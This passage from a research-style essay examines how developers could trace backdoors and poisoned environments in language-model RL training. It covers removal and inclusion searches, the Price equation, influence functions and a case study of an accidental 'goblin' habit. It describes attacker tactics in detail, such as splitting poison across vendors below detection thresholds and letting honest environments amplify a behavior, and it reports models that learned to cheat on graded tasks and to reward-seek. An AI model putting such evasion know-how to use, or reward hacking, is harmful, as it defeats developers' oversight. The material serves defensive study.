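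In the inclusion version, each run trains only on half of the remaining suspects. This also takes ten runs, but they keep getting smaller. If cost is proportional to the number of environments, all ten cost about as much as one full run, or $24 million by the earlier estimate. The ten removal runs cost about as much as nine full runs, or $216 million. In either search, if noise gives each run a 5% chance of misleading the developer, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

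The removal search fails when two poisons are redundant. Eventually a split puts them on different sides, and removing one side leaves the behavior in place because the other side still contains a poison. The developer wrongly clears the removed side and restores it for the next run. The behavior then persists whatever the developer removes, and the search ends on an essentially random environment. With 1,000 environments and two redundant poisons, that environment is one of the poisons only about 1% of the time. Removing it as a final check would at least reveal the mistake, because the behavior would remain.

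The inclusion search works despite redundancy because training on any half that contains a poisoned environment produces the behavior. The search takes ten runs to find one of the two poisoned environments. The developer then retrains on everything else, finds that the behavior remains, and searches again for the other.

With joint causes, the inclusion search fails because once a split separates the two causes, no later run contains both. The behavior then never appears, and the search again ends at a nearly arbitrary environment. The removal search works because leaving out either cause makes the behavior disappear. After finding one cause, the developer can keep it in the training data and repeat the search among the other environments to find the second.

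A developer can guard against both problems by training on each half separately instead of inferring one result from the other. If exactly one half produces the behavior, the search continues there. If both do, the causes are redundant, and the developer should search each half. If neither does, the behavior depends on something from both halves, and the developer can search one half while keeping all of the other in the training data. Testing both halves doubles the number of runs at each step. The developer should also include some trusted environments in every run, because the search might otherwise separate a poison from clean data it requires to work.

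### Splitting the poison

Testing one environment at a time can miss every poisoned environment. The smallest such case has three poisoned environments, any two of which are enough to teach the backdoor. Training on one alone (an inclusion test) doesn't teach the backdoor, and removing one (a removal test) leaves the other two, which still teach it. A developer could run both tests on all 1,000 environments, 2,000 runs in total, without seeing any change. The backdoor disappears only when the developer removes two of the three together, and there are 499,500 pairs to test among 1,000 environments.

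An attacker might create something similar just by dividing the poison into small enough portions. With 100,000 clean lists, Clarke and colleagues got these rates of German answers to Michael:

| Poisoned lists | German answers at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

Suppose the attacker spreads 2,800 poisoned lists over seven sources, 400 in each. Adding any one source to the clean data gives a rate of 0%, so even an inclusion test with the right clean data would miss it. Removing any one source leaves 2,400 lists, which should still give a rate of about 70%, so each source is redundant when the other six are present. If the developer removes six sources together, the rate falls to 0%.

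Developers can remove environments in natural groups, such as everything from one vendor, everything by one author, or all tasks built from the same template. If all seven sources come from one vendor, a single run without that vendor's environments would reveal the cause. To avoid this, an attacker would have to work through several vendors, which is harder to organize. Testing every pair of 20 vendors would take only 190 runs, but at $24 million each they would still cost about $4.6 billion. Repeatedly halving the list of vendors and training on both halves would take far fewer runs.

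## Experiments on behavior carried from one environment to another

An attacker can hide behind honest environments that amplify a behavior only if the model carries the behavior from the attacker's tasks into other people's tasks and the behavior correlates with higher scores there. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this whole process in a language model. The evidence covers separate parts of it, and the rest has to come from toy calculations.

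### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewards

A behavior can spread even if the verifier never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to track inherited traits in a population. In the paper's version, the population is all the outputs the model might produce.

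Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait. For a simple behavior, s is 1 if the output shows it and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the average of s over the model's outputs, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability:

ω = (probability after the step) / (probability before the step)

The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. The new level of the trait is the old average with each output reweighted by ω, which is the average of ωs. The change in the trait is therefore

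ΔT = average(ωs) − average(s) = average(ωs) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common if training boosts the outputs that show it more than the others, whatever the reason. Suppose 10% of outputs show the trait, and a training step makes these 1.2 times as likely on average. The covariance between showing the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies an output's probability is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, which equals the trait's rise from 10% to 12%.

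If s measures something inside the model, such as the activity of a feature, the same output can have a different score after the step. The equation then has a second term, the average of ωΔs. This term is zero for behavior scored from the output alone.

The equation is true by definition, so Soubki and colleagues instead tested whether a modest number of sampled outputs gives a good estimate of the covariance. They first used a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned a reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. During training, the trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

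### The hint experiment

Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The verifier rewarded only correct answers, regardless of the hint. In five versions of the training, the hint was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, and a sixth version had no hints. They ran each version with three seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

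They then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model. They asked each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another. By the end of training, models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other three versions, changing the hint made almost no difference. The sum of the estimated covariances over all 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means following every hint.

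The cutoff makes sense. The example question has four options, so a hint that is correct 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and copying it earns no extra reward. A hint that is correct half the time was probably more accurate than this model's own arithmetic.

The verifier had no flaws, so a developer tracing a poison would find nothing wrong by checking only the scoring, which rewarded correct sums. Yet training in this environment produced a model that abandons the right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Copying the hint was also a way to earn the reward, so it is closer to a shortcut than to a passenger. The trait in the simulation is a better example of a passenger because it had no effect on the score.

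Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on math word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The estimated and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98. All the features leveled off after about three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A trait associated with reward early in training may stop being so as the model improves, so we can't assume that an unpoisoned environment will keep amplifying it.

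### A ledger of each environment's contribution

The equation may let a developer trace a behavior without retraining. The total change in T is the sum of the changes at each step, so the developer could compute the covariance for each step and credit it to the environment that supplied that step's rollouts. If a step mixes several environments, the developer has to divide its effect among them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on RL with verifiable rewards, expresses the growth of an output's probability as an average over all the training prompts, with a factor for how strongly a rollout on one prompt affects outputs on another. Apart from noise, that average splits into one part per environment.

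Such a ledger requires only saved versions of the model and some new outputs to score, so it would take far less compute than repeating the run. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast them, so the ledger also does not describe what would have happened without an environment.

It also works poorly for rare behavior. In the hint experiment, each estimate used 1,024 responses, two to each of 512 questions. If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of outputs, there is a 36% chance that a sample of that size doesn't contain it, and the estimated covariance is then zero. For a backdoor, the sampled prompts would also have to include the trigger.

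### Whether behavior crosses into other environments

The hint experiment used one kind of task, so it is evidence about amplification but not carry-over. Two experiments on much larger models are relevant to carry-over.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added realistic conversations to its usual RL training and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. These conversations were a small share of the data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores for deception and reward hacking, and training without health or science data improved health benchmark results.

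The comparison with ordinary training is effectively a removal test, so it measures the total effect of the added conversations. Some of the improvement may have come from the other environments, if they rewarded the same traits once the model showed those traits more often. The reported results don't separate this indirect effect from direct carry-over.

Bad behavior seems to carry over less readily from one environment to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment published in August 2026 by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks. With ordinary users it was no worse than the regular model, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the prompt told it that someone would grade the answer and made the grader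 clearly visible.

This limit is reassuring about how the model treats its users, but much less so about amplification. Every RL environment is a graded task, and the cheating spread to graded tasks, where another verifier might reward it. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from honest tasks is still an exception.

### A head start for an honest environment

A small calculation shows how amplification affects attribution. Suppose a model shows some behavior in 0.1% of its outputs. A poisoned environment raises this to 5%, and the rest of training takes place in an honest environment where the behavior happens to correlate with reward. Each training step there multiplies the odds of the behavior, p/(1 − p), by 1.05. This multiplier stays the same however common the behavior is, which is a strong assumption.

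After 80 honest steps, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.05^80, or about 50. The rate is then 72.3% with the poison and 4.7% without it. A removal test with fresh rollouts attributes this 67.6-point difference to the poison, while the ledger attributes only the 4.9 points that the poison added directly.

| Honest steps | Rate with the poison | Rate without it | Poison's credit, ledger | Poison's credit, removal test | Honest environment's credit, either method |
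|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 0.2% | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 72.3% | 4.7% | 4.9 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| 101 | 87.9% | 12.1% | 4.9 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 4.9 | 5.4 | 94.9 |

The two methods agree about the honest environment because it came last, so there was no later training for it to influence.

The ledger goes wrong because the size of an honest step's entry depends on how common the behavior already is. In this example the covariance for one honest step is

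0.05 p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.05p)

which comes to 0.005 points when the rate is 0.1% and 0.24 points when it is 5%. The poison makes the same honest step count for 47 times as much, but the ledger gives the honest environment all of the credit. It ranks the poison first for only 15 honest steps.

A removal test ranks the poison first for 81 steps. By then, the honest environment alone would have raised the behavior to 5%, as much as the poison did. The poison's removal effect keeps growing until about step 101, then shrinks because the behavior would have become common anyway. A developer who retrained without the poison would still get a model that shows the behavior 94.5% of the time after 200 steps. The removal test correctly shows that discarding the poisoned environment would not have prevented this, but it has become a poor way to find a saboteur.

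The developer can recover some of the evidence by comparing the two runs throughout training instead of only at the end. Under these assumptions, the poison moves the whole curve forward by 81 steps, and this lead never shrinks. A short test, like the two-round one by Liu and colleagues, could also easily miss the amplification, because after two honest steps the removal effect is only 5.4 points, barely more than the ledger's 4.9.

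The ledger also depends on the order of training. If the 80 honest steps came before the poison, the rate would first rise from 0.1% to 4.7%. A poison that multiplied the odds by the same factor as before, about 53, would then raise it to 72.3%. The final model is the same, but the poison now accounts for 67.6 points in the ledger and the honest environment for 4.6. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of about 36 points each.

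Much of the disagreement between the ledger and the removal test comes from measuring in percentage points. In log-odds, the poison adds 3.96 and the 80 honest steps add 3.90 in either order, so the two methods agree exactly. A developer who tracks log-odds could therefore spot a poison that moves a behavior from very rare to uncommon, a change that hardly shows in percentage points, although rare behavior is the hardest to measure.

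### When rare behavior grows more slowly

The constant multiplier probably overstates how fast rare behavior grows, because GRPO cannot reinforce behavior that doesn't appear in a group of rollouts. The honest environment should therefore amplify the behavior much more slowly if the poisoned environment hasn't made it common first.

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects its RL training, built a toy model with this property. Training pushes on each possible action in proportion to its advantage times the probability of sampling it. If each output either shows a behavior or doesn't, and the verifier scores outputs that show it higher by a fixed amount on average, the log-odds of the behavior rise at each step in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an output shows the behavior.

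Suppose we rerun the example with this rule and set the learning speed so that the model with the poison again reaches 72% after 80 honest steps. After 200 steps, it reaches 97.6%. Without the poison, the rate is still about 0.1%, and the honest environment would need roughly 2,700 steps to raise it to 5%. The effect of removing the poison therefore stays large instead of shrinking.

Replaying the recorded rollouts now gives a different answer from collecting new ones. In simple policies of this kind, a recorded rollout changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the current probabilities are, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The behavior is common in the recorded rollouts, so training on them would raise its rate to 43% even in a model without the poison. If that model generated its own rollouts, it would hardly ever produce the behavior, and the honest environment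 would have almost nothing to reward.

| After 200 honest steps | Poison's credit | Honest environment's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 4.9 | 92.6 |
| Removal test with replay | 54.2 | 92.6 |
| Removal test with recollection | 97.5 | 92.6 |

Only recollection ranks the poison first. People who expect an adaptive attacker worry about this situation, but even here replay gives the poison so much credit that an investigator would not overlook it. Many training programs also give less weight to recorded text that the current model would rarely write, which should bring replay closer to recollection. With the constant multiplier, replay and recollection agree because recorded and fresh rollouts change the odds by the same factor.

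In Geodesic's own examples, several behaviors compete. When two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less, whichever of the two starts out more common eventually dominates, and its lead over the other never stops growing. A poison that makes one of two equally good ways of doing a task more common than the other could therefore permanently determine which one dominates. Unlike in the constant-multiplier example, further honest training would not make the poison irrelevant, so a removal test could detect it at the end of the run.

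When one behavior earns more reward than another, the model's initial behavior matters less in the long run. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns honest solutions, but with enough training it always ends up cheating. Here, a poison that makes cheating more common only speeds up a result that training in the environment would have produced anyway.

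Chance can also determine which action dominates. Simulated runs that started perfectly balanced between two actions, with small batches and large steps, often ended with one dominant, depending on which the policy happened to sample early. Geodesic warns that these examples do not prove that language models behave the same way.

### The order of training

In both calculations, the model's past affects its future only through the current rate of the behavior. Real networks can also differ in what they have learned to respond to, and when they do, the order of training may change the final model.

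Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how behavior carries from one environment to another using small image-reading agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain shape and color, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on one goal followed by another, with 3 million steps per stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, making 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

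The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even when the second goal had nothing in common with the first.

When the two goals shared a feature, the order in which the agent learned them could significantly change its final preferences. Suppose an agent first learns to reach a black cross and then a red cross. It can succeed in the second stage by looking for crosses, so it has little reason to learn about red. Brown and Young found that the shared feature became more attractive, while the new feature became much less attractive than it would have without the overlap.

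The persistence of early preferences helps tracing, since a poison's direct effect may survive a lot of later training. The dependence on order makes tracing harder, because an inclusion test that adds a suspect environment at the end of training could give a different result from one that puts it where it was in the original run. A removal test should keep the other environments in their original order, or the developer won't know whether the removal or the new order changed the result.

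Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences fairly well by simulating how a few hidden variables change during training, even for types of training sequence they had not used to fit the method. So the effects of order are fairly predictable, at least in mazes. These agents were far simpler than language models, though, and trained on one goal at a time. Order should matter less when developers mix many environments into every training step, but nobody has measured how much less for a planted behavior.

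### What the theories predict for varied training

A frontier model trains in many environments at once, and some researchers expect this variety to affect which traits spread. They start from what Redwood Research calls the behavioral selection model, in which training favors patterns of thought that lead to rewarded behavior, and initially more likely patterns have an advantage.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, applies this idea to reward-seeking, where a model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts accordingly. In the toy model, each rollout uses either this reasoning or task-specific skills. Both approaches can eventually earn full marks, but they may start at different levels and improve at different speeds. What the model learns in one environment partly transfers to others.

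Training on more varied environments favors behaviors that transfer well between them. Suppose a tenth of what a model learns in each environment carries over to each of the others. A behavior rewarded in all of 50 environments is then reinforced 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as strongly as it would be in one, while a behavior rewarded in only one environment gets no reinforcement from the other 49. The essay predicts that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the number of environments grows, if it improves scores on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. Enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare.

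This is a prediction, not an experimental result. The essay assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not make reward-seeking more effective, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that the toy model ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking only works on top of ordinary skill, a model might do better to improve the ordinary skill. The author suggests testing the assumptions on language models set up for the purpose, because real training runs would be too hard to analyze.

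Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) makes a similar prediction in a more general framework. It breaks the change in a trait into separate training pressures and predicts that, with fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines, but support for the breakdown doesn't by itself show that variety will have this effect in a frontier run.

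If the prediction is right, variety gives an attacker more honest environments that might amplify a widely useful habit, but it may also make the attacker easier to find. In the constant-multiplier example, suppose the 80 honest steps come from 40 environments, two steps each. Removing the poison still lowers the rate by 67.6 points, but removing any one honest environment at the end lowers it by only about 2. The poison would now rank first even in the ledger, because it adds 4.9 points and no honest environment adds more than about 2.5. An attacker would be harder to trace if one large honest environment did most of the amplifying.

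The advantage shrinks when the honest environments would have taught the habit anyway. After 200 honest steps from 100 environments, the poison still has the largest removal effect, but that effect is only 5.4 points. If results vary between seeds as much as Nautiyal found, a developer would need a great many runs to distinguish it from chance.

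## Tests of attribution against hostile data

Nobody appears to have tested attribution against an attacker who works through other people's RL environments. Researchers have tested it against poisoned data in supervised learning, mostly with image classifiers. Attribution methods often miss the poison in these tests, even though the training set is fixed, so replay and recollection give the same answer and anyone can check it by retraining without the suspect data.

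These misses are estimator failures. The counterfactual is clear, but the method poorly estimates the result of retraining, and a better method could get it right. In a definitional failure, two methods correctly estimate different counterfactuals and identify different environments as responsible, as replay and recollection could with environments A and B. Greater accuracy would not resolve that disagreement. So when an attribution method misses poison in a fixed dataset, that is not evidence that the choice of counterfactual matters.

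### Why influence functions underestimate some poisons

A standard influence function estimates how the model's parameters would change without training example i as

H⁻¹ g_i

where g_i is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. Where the curvature is high, the training data hold the model firmly in place, and deleting one example moves it only a little.

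*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains why influence functions usually underestimate the effect of deleting an example. Deletion also removes the curvature the example contributed to the loss, so the remaining data constrain the model less and it moves farther than the formula predicts. The error is negligible when examples far outnumber parameters. It can be large when there are about as many parameters as examples, or more, because a single example can then supply most of the curvature in some direction.

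Their correction uses the Hessian of the data without example i. In logistic regression, this means dividing the ordinary estimate by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the example's leverage, the fraction of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from the example itself. For an example with a leverage of 0.9, the corrected estimate is ten times the ordinary one.

The corrected formula is exact for a single deletion in linear regression, so we can use linear regression to show why this matters for poisons. Suppose two mislabeled examples each have a label 1 unit away from what a model trained without them would predict. We want to know how far each one pulled the model's prediction toward the wrong label.

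| Leverage | True effect | Ordinary estimate | Rescaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The model has almost memorized the second example, so its error and gradient on that example are small. The ordinary formula therefore ranks the second example below the first, although the second's true effect is more than four times as large.

Rubinstein and Hopkins ran a similar test with a classifier that distinguishes trucks from cars. They added a wrongly labeled picture to the training set, then estimated how much removing it would change the classifier's prediction for that picture. The ordinary estimates tended to be too low, and the rescaled ones came much closer to the actual effect.

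Underestimates do little harm if they are all too small by the same factor, because the ranking of suspects doesn't change. This is often roughly the case. But for a set of cat and dog pictures, the ordinary estimates also ranked groups of removed examples incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction only on logistic regression, and they do not expect it to be a secure general defense against poisoning. The method corrects the estimate for each example separately and then adds them up, and their accuracy theorem assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions. The tasks in a poisoned environment would probably violate that assumption, because they all push the model the same way. For ten identical examples with a leverage of 0.09 each, the method divides each estimate by 0.91, but removing all ten together requires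 dividing by 0.1, so the total is about nine times too small. Recalculating the curvature once without the whole group avoids this error.

### Tracing a poison from one bad output

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single image that a poisoned classifier gets wrong and calculates every training example's influence on that output. It then relabels the image at random, blurs it, rotates it or edits it in some other ordinary way, and calculates the influences again. These edits break the link between the poisoned examples and the bad output, so their influence drops sharply, while the influence of clean examples shows no consistent trend. The method flags the examples whose influence drops under nearly all of the edits, and the developer retrains without them.

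The tests covered three kinds of poison on two sets of 50,000 small images, of which 125 to 500 were poisoned. A repair counted as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. The new method succeeded in all six cases, while EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate influence functions in large networks, succeeded in only three. The new method uses EK-FAC to calculate its scores, so both methods were applied to the same data and the same question. The failures came from how EK-FAC's scores were interpreted, which makes this an unusually clean example of estimator failure.

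The method also flags far too many clean images, with only 2 to 37% of flagged images actually poisoned. This matters less when the goal is to identify the vendor that supplied the poisoned images. In one case, the method caught 97 of 500 poisoned images along with about 2,800 clean ones. If 100 vendors had each supplied 500 images, all the poisoned ones came from one vendor, and the false alarms fell evenly on the others, each honest vendor would have about 29 flagged images, compared with 97 for the guilty one.

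Removing the flagged images in that case stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 403 poisoned images instead left its success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the poisoned images were entirely responsible for the attack. The clean images in the flagged set may also have contributed, because the second test did not remove them.

The starting point for attribution can matter too. On one of the two datasets, Li and colleagues traced influence on a known poisoned training image instead of on the misclassified one, and retraining no longer stopped the attack. A developer should therefore start from the model's bad behavior, even after finding a suspicious task.

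Results for language models vary widely. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports that when 10% of the data used to fine-tune a summarization model was poisoned, the poisoned examples were concentrated among those with the highest influence scores. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a case with a known cause but no attacker, in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched those of the model's harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Both models had been trained on the same code, so the strength of the signal depends heavily on the model.

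The weaker signal could still be useful for judging whole environments. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the average of 100 insecure examples would exceed the average of 100 secure ones more than 99% of the time, even for Qwen. But honest environments also differ from one another, and averaging over more examples from each doesn't remove those differences.

### When the attacker knows the method

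Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that people can deliberately manipulate attribution scores, as did Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. Neither team was trying to hide a poison.

Hiding a poison is harder because it still has to change the model. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for tracing poison to groups of training examples. The method splits the examples into two groups by their effect on the model's weights, then approximates a model that never learned from one group. If the attack remains just as strong, the method clears that group and repeats the process with the rest. In each of nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned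 examples. In one of these cases, ordinary influence functions scored below 69% on both measures.

Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the training process and the tracing method. In one series of face recognition tests, disguising the poison cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, but the method still found about 97% of the poison. With more disguise, the attack stopped working. Another approach kept the attack's success rate above 97%, but tracing also remained about 97% accurate. The researchers also tested two triggers that led to the same wrong answer. Such redundancy can defeat a removal test, but the method grouped the two sets of poison together because they affected the weights in similar ways.

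Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, found a similar trade-off in language models. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and looks for content that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating on some task. It doesn't trace anything to the training data. They designed 12 poisons to evade the method, all of which were weaker than the originals. Only two still worked at least 60% of the time, and the method caught both. However, an earlier variant of the poison stayed above 60% and went undetected.

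These results support the view that a poison strong enough to be useful to an attacker can usually be found. But the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the defenses, and a determined attacker might do better. None of the attacks worked by changing what data the model would later generate, so they do not test the definitional problem.

### What an attacker gives up by working indirectly

An attacker who exploits the definitional problem by relying on honest environments to amplify a behavior makes the attack less reliable. This has been argued but not yet shown experimentally.

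A direct poison needs only its own tasks to work, and Guo and colleagues' poison worked in every combination they tried. An indirect poison also depends on four other conditions. An honest environment must reward the behavior, the model must train there after being exposed to the poison, training must continue long enough for the behavior to spread, and the behavior must not die out by chance while it is still rare. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of holding, there is a 24% chance that all four hold.

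How much the attacker gains can depend on when training stops. If it stops too early, the behavior the attacker wants is still rare. If it runs long enough, the honest environments may teach that behavior even without the poison, as in the earlier example with a constant multiplier, and the attacker gains almost nothing.

An outside supplier may not know which other environments a developer uses, in what order, or when training will stop. Sun and colleagues similarly assume that an attacker targeting supervised fine-tuning can add data but can't control its order. The supplier is also unlikely to know the seed or be able to predict its effect.

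Unreliability deters an attacker less if they can try several times. If a vendor sells the same poisoned environment to four developers, and the attack has an independent 24% chance of working on each, it will work on at least one about 67% of the time. Developers may not notice the failures because the behavior stays rare.

An insider at the developer may know the full list of environments, the schedule and the planned stopping point. That knowledge removes much of the uncertainty, but not the variation between seeds. Such an insider may also have simpler ways to tamper with the model.

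### Defenses that avoid the choice of definition

A developer can make indirect attacks even less reliable by randomizing which environments enter which training runs. If each environment has a 50% chance of being included, the attacker can't count on any particular honest environment to amplify the behavior. Randomizing doesn't require a definition of attribution, but it helps less if many honest environments would reward the behavior, since every run will include some of them.

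The same randomization can help with tracing. The developer compares the runs that included an environment with those that did not, which gives its average effect across random combinations of the others. Every run generates its own rollouts, so this method always uses recollected data. It also works for causes that mislead tests of one environment at a time. If the backdoor's success rate is 72%, each of two redundant poisons has an average effect of 36 percentage points, because it makes a difference only in the half of the runs that leave out the other. The average effect is also 36 points for each of two joint causes, and for each of three poisons when any two are enough.

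Nobody appears to have tried this on a poisoned RL run, and it would be expensive. If results vary between seeds as much as Nautiyal's did, it would take roughly 80 runs to put a score of 36 points four standard errors above zero. That margin is enough to pick out the poisons among 1,000 environments. By the earlier estimate, 80 half-size runs would cost almost $1 billion. The method is therefore practical only for small models, which may not learn the same backdoor, or for runs the developer wanted to do anyway.

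A more certain remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from before the first task of the suspect environment. This removes all of the environment's influence, both direct and indirect. It requires neither an experiment nor a definition of attribution, because the checkpoint was saved before the environment was used. The developer can then continue training without the environment. If the environment first appeared 80% of the way through a $24 million run, repeating the rest would cost about $5 million. But if the developer mixes all the environments from the first step, the only safe checkpoint is the starting model.

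Checkpoints can also show when a behavior became common, provided that the developer knows how to bring it out. Like the ledger described earlier, they may point to an unpoisoned environment that amplified the behavior. Dividing the credit among environments requires a definition of counterfactual attribution.

A developer can also remove all of one supplier's environments together and retrain with fresh rollouts, which avoids having to choose a definition of counterfactual attribution. Evidence for removing the whole group comes from supervised learning, where earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that removing a random half of the poisoned images and retraining failed to stop a fairly simple attack, but removing all of them stopped it. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, also try to identify the responsible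 participant when many parties train a shared model on their own data. No one seems to have tested removal by supplier in an RL run with several suppliers.

Developers can also inspect environments before training, when there is no effect to attribute yet. They have tested this extensively, but on accidental faults. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and the models found a way in 22% of them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for command-line work remove leaked solutions before training, restrict the model's access while it works, and review its attempts afterward, excluding confirmed cheating from the training data.

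Inspecting environments before training still misses many flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on RL with collective rewards, describes a pre-training audit followed by 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the correct solution through the project's version history. Malicious changes may be harder to recognize than careless ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a study in which a language model judge detected malicious code patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

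Automatic screening has worked better on collections of images and text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that a group of examples would jointly push a model toward an unusual association. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones before training. Some attacks designed to evade it succeeded, and it also discarded data from collections that contained no poison.

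An audit that looks only for faulty scoring would miss a poison like the one Guo and colleagues used, which left the verifier intact. But fixing accidental faults in honest environments can weaken an indirect attack that relies on one of those faults to reward the behavior it targets. Such fixes won't help if the behavior leads to correct answers, as copying hints did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment when the hints were usually right.

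## Observations: tracing behaviors in real training runs

Developers and outside researchers have traced several unwanted behaviors to their sources in real post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In each case, the developers had taught the model the behavior by accident, so there was no attacker trying to mislead the investigators.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

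OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) explains how the company traced the habit to its source. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

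A few months later the habit was much more noticeable in GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at where it occurred. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model, "Nerdy", came with a prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

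The prompt accounted for some of this. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts on the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature rollouts higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A reward unaffected by creature mentions would have scored them higher in about half.

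Comparing rollouts on the same task rules out the explanation that the model mentions creatures more often in easy tasks. It doesn't show that the grader rewarded the word itself, since rollouts with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. The habit could grow in either case, because a trait spreads whenever it occurs together with high scores, as the covariance account predicts.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from prompted to unprompted responses, and suggests that a feedback loop then reinforced it: some rewarded rollouts contained goblins, developers reused rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's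 fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also revealed similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Why the goblins came back

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

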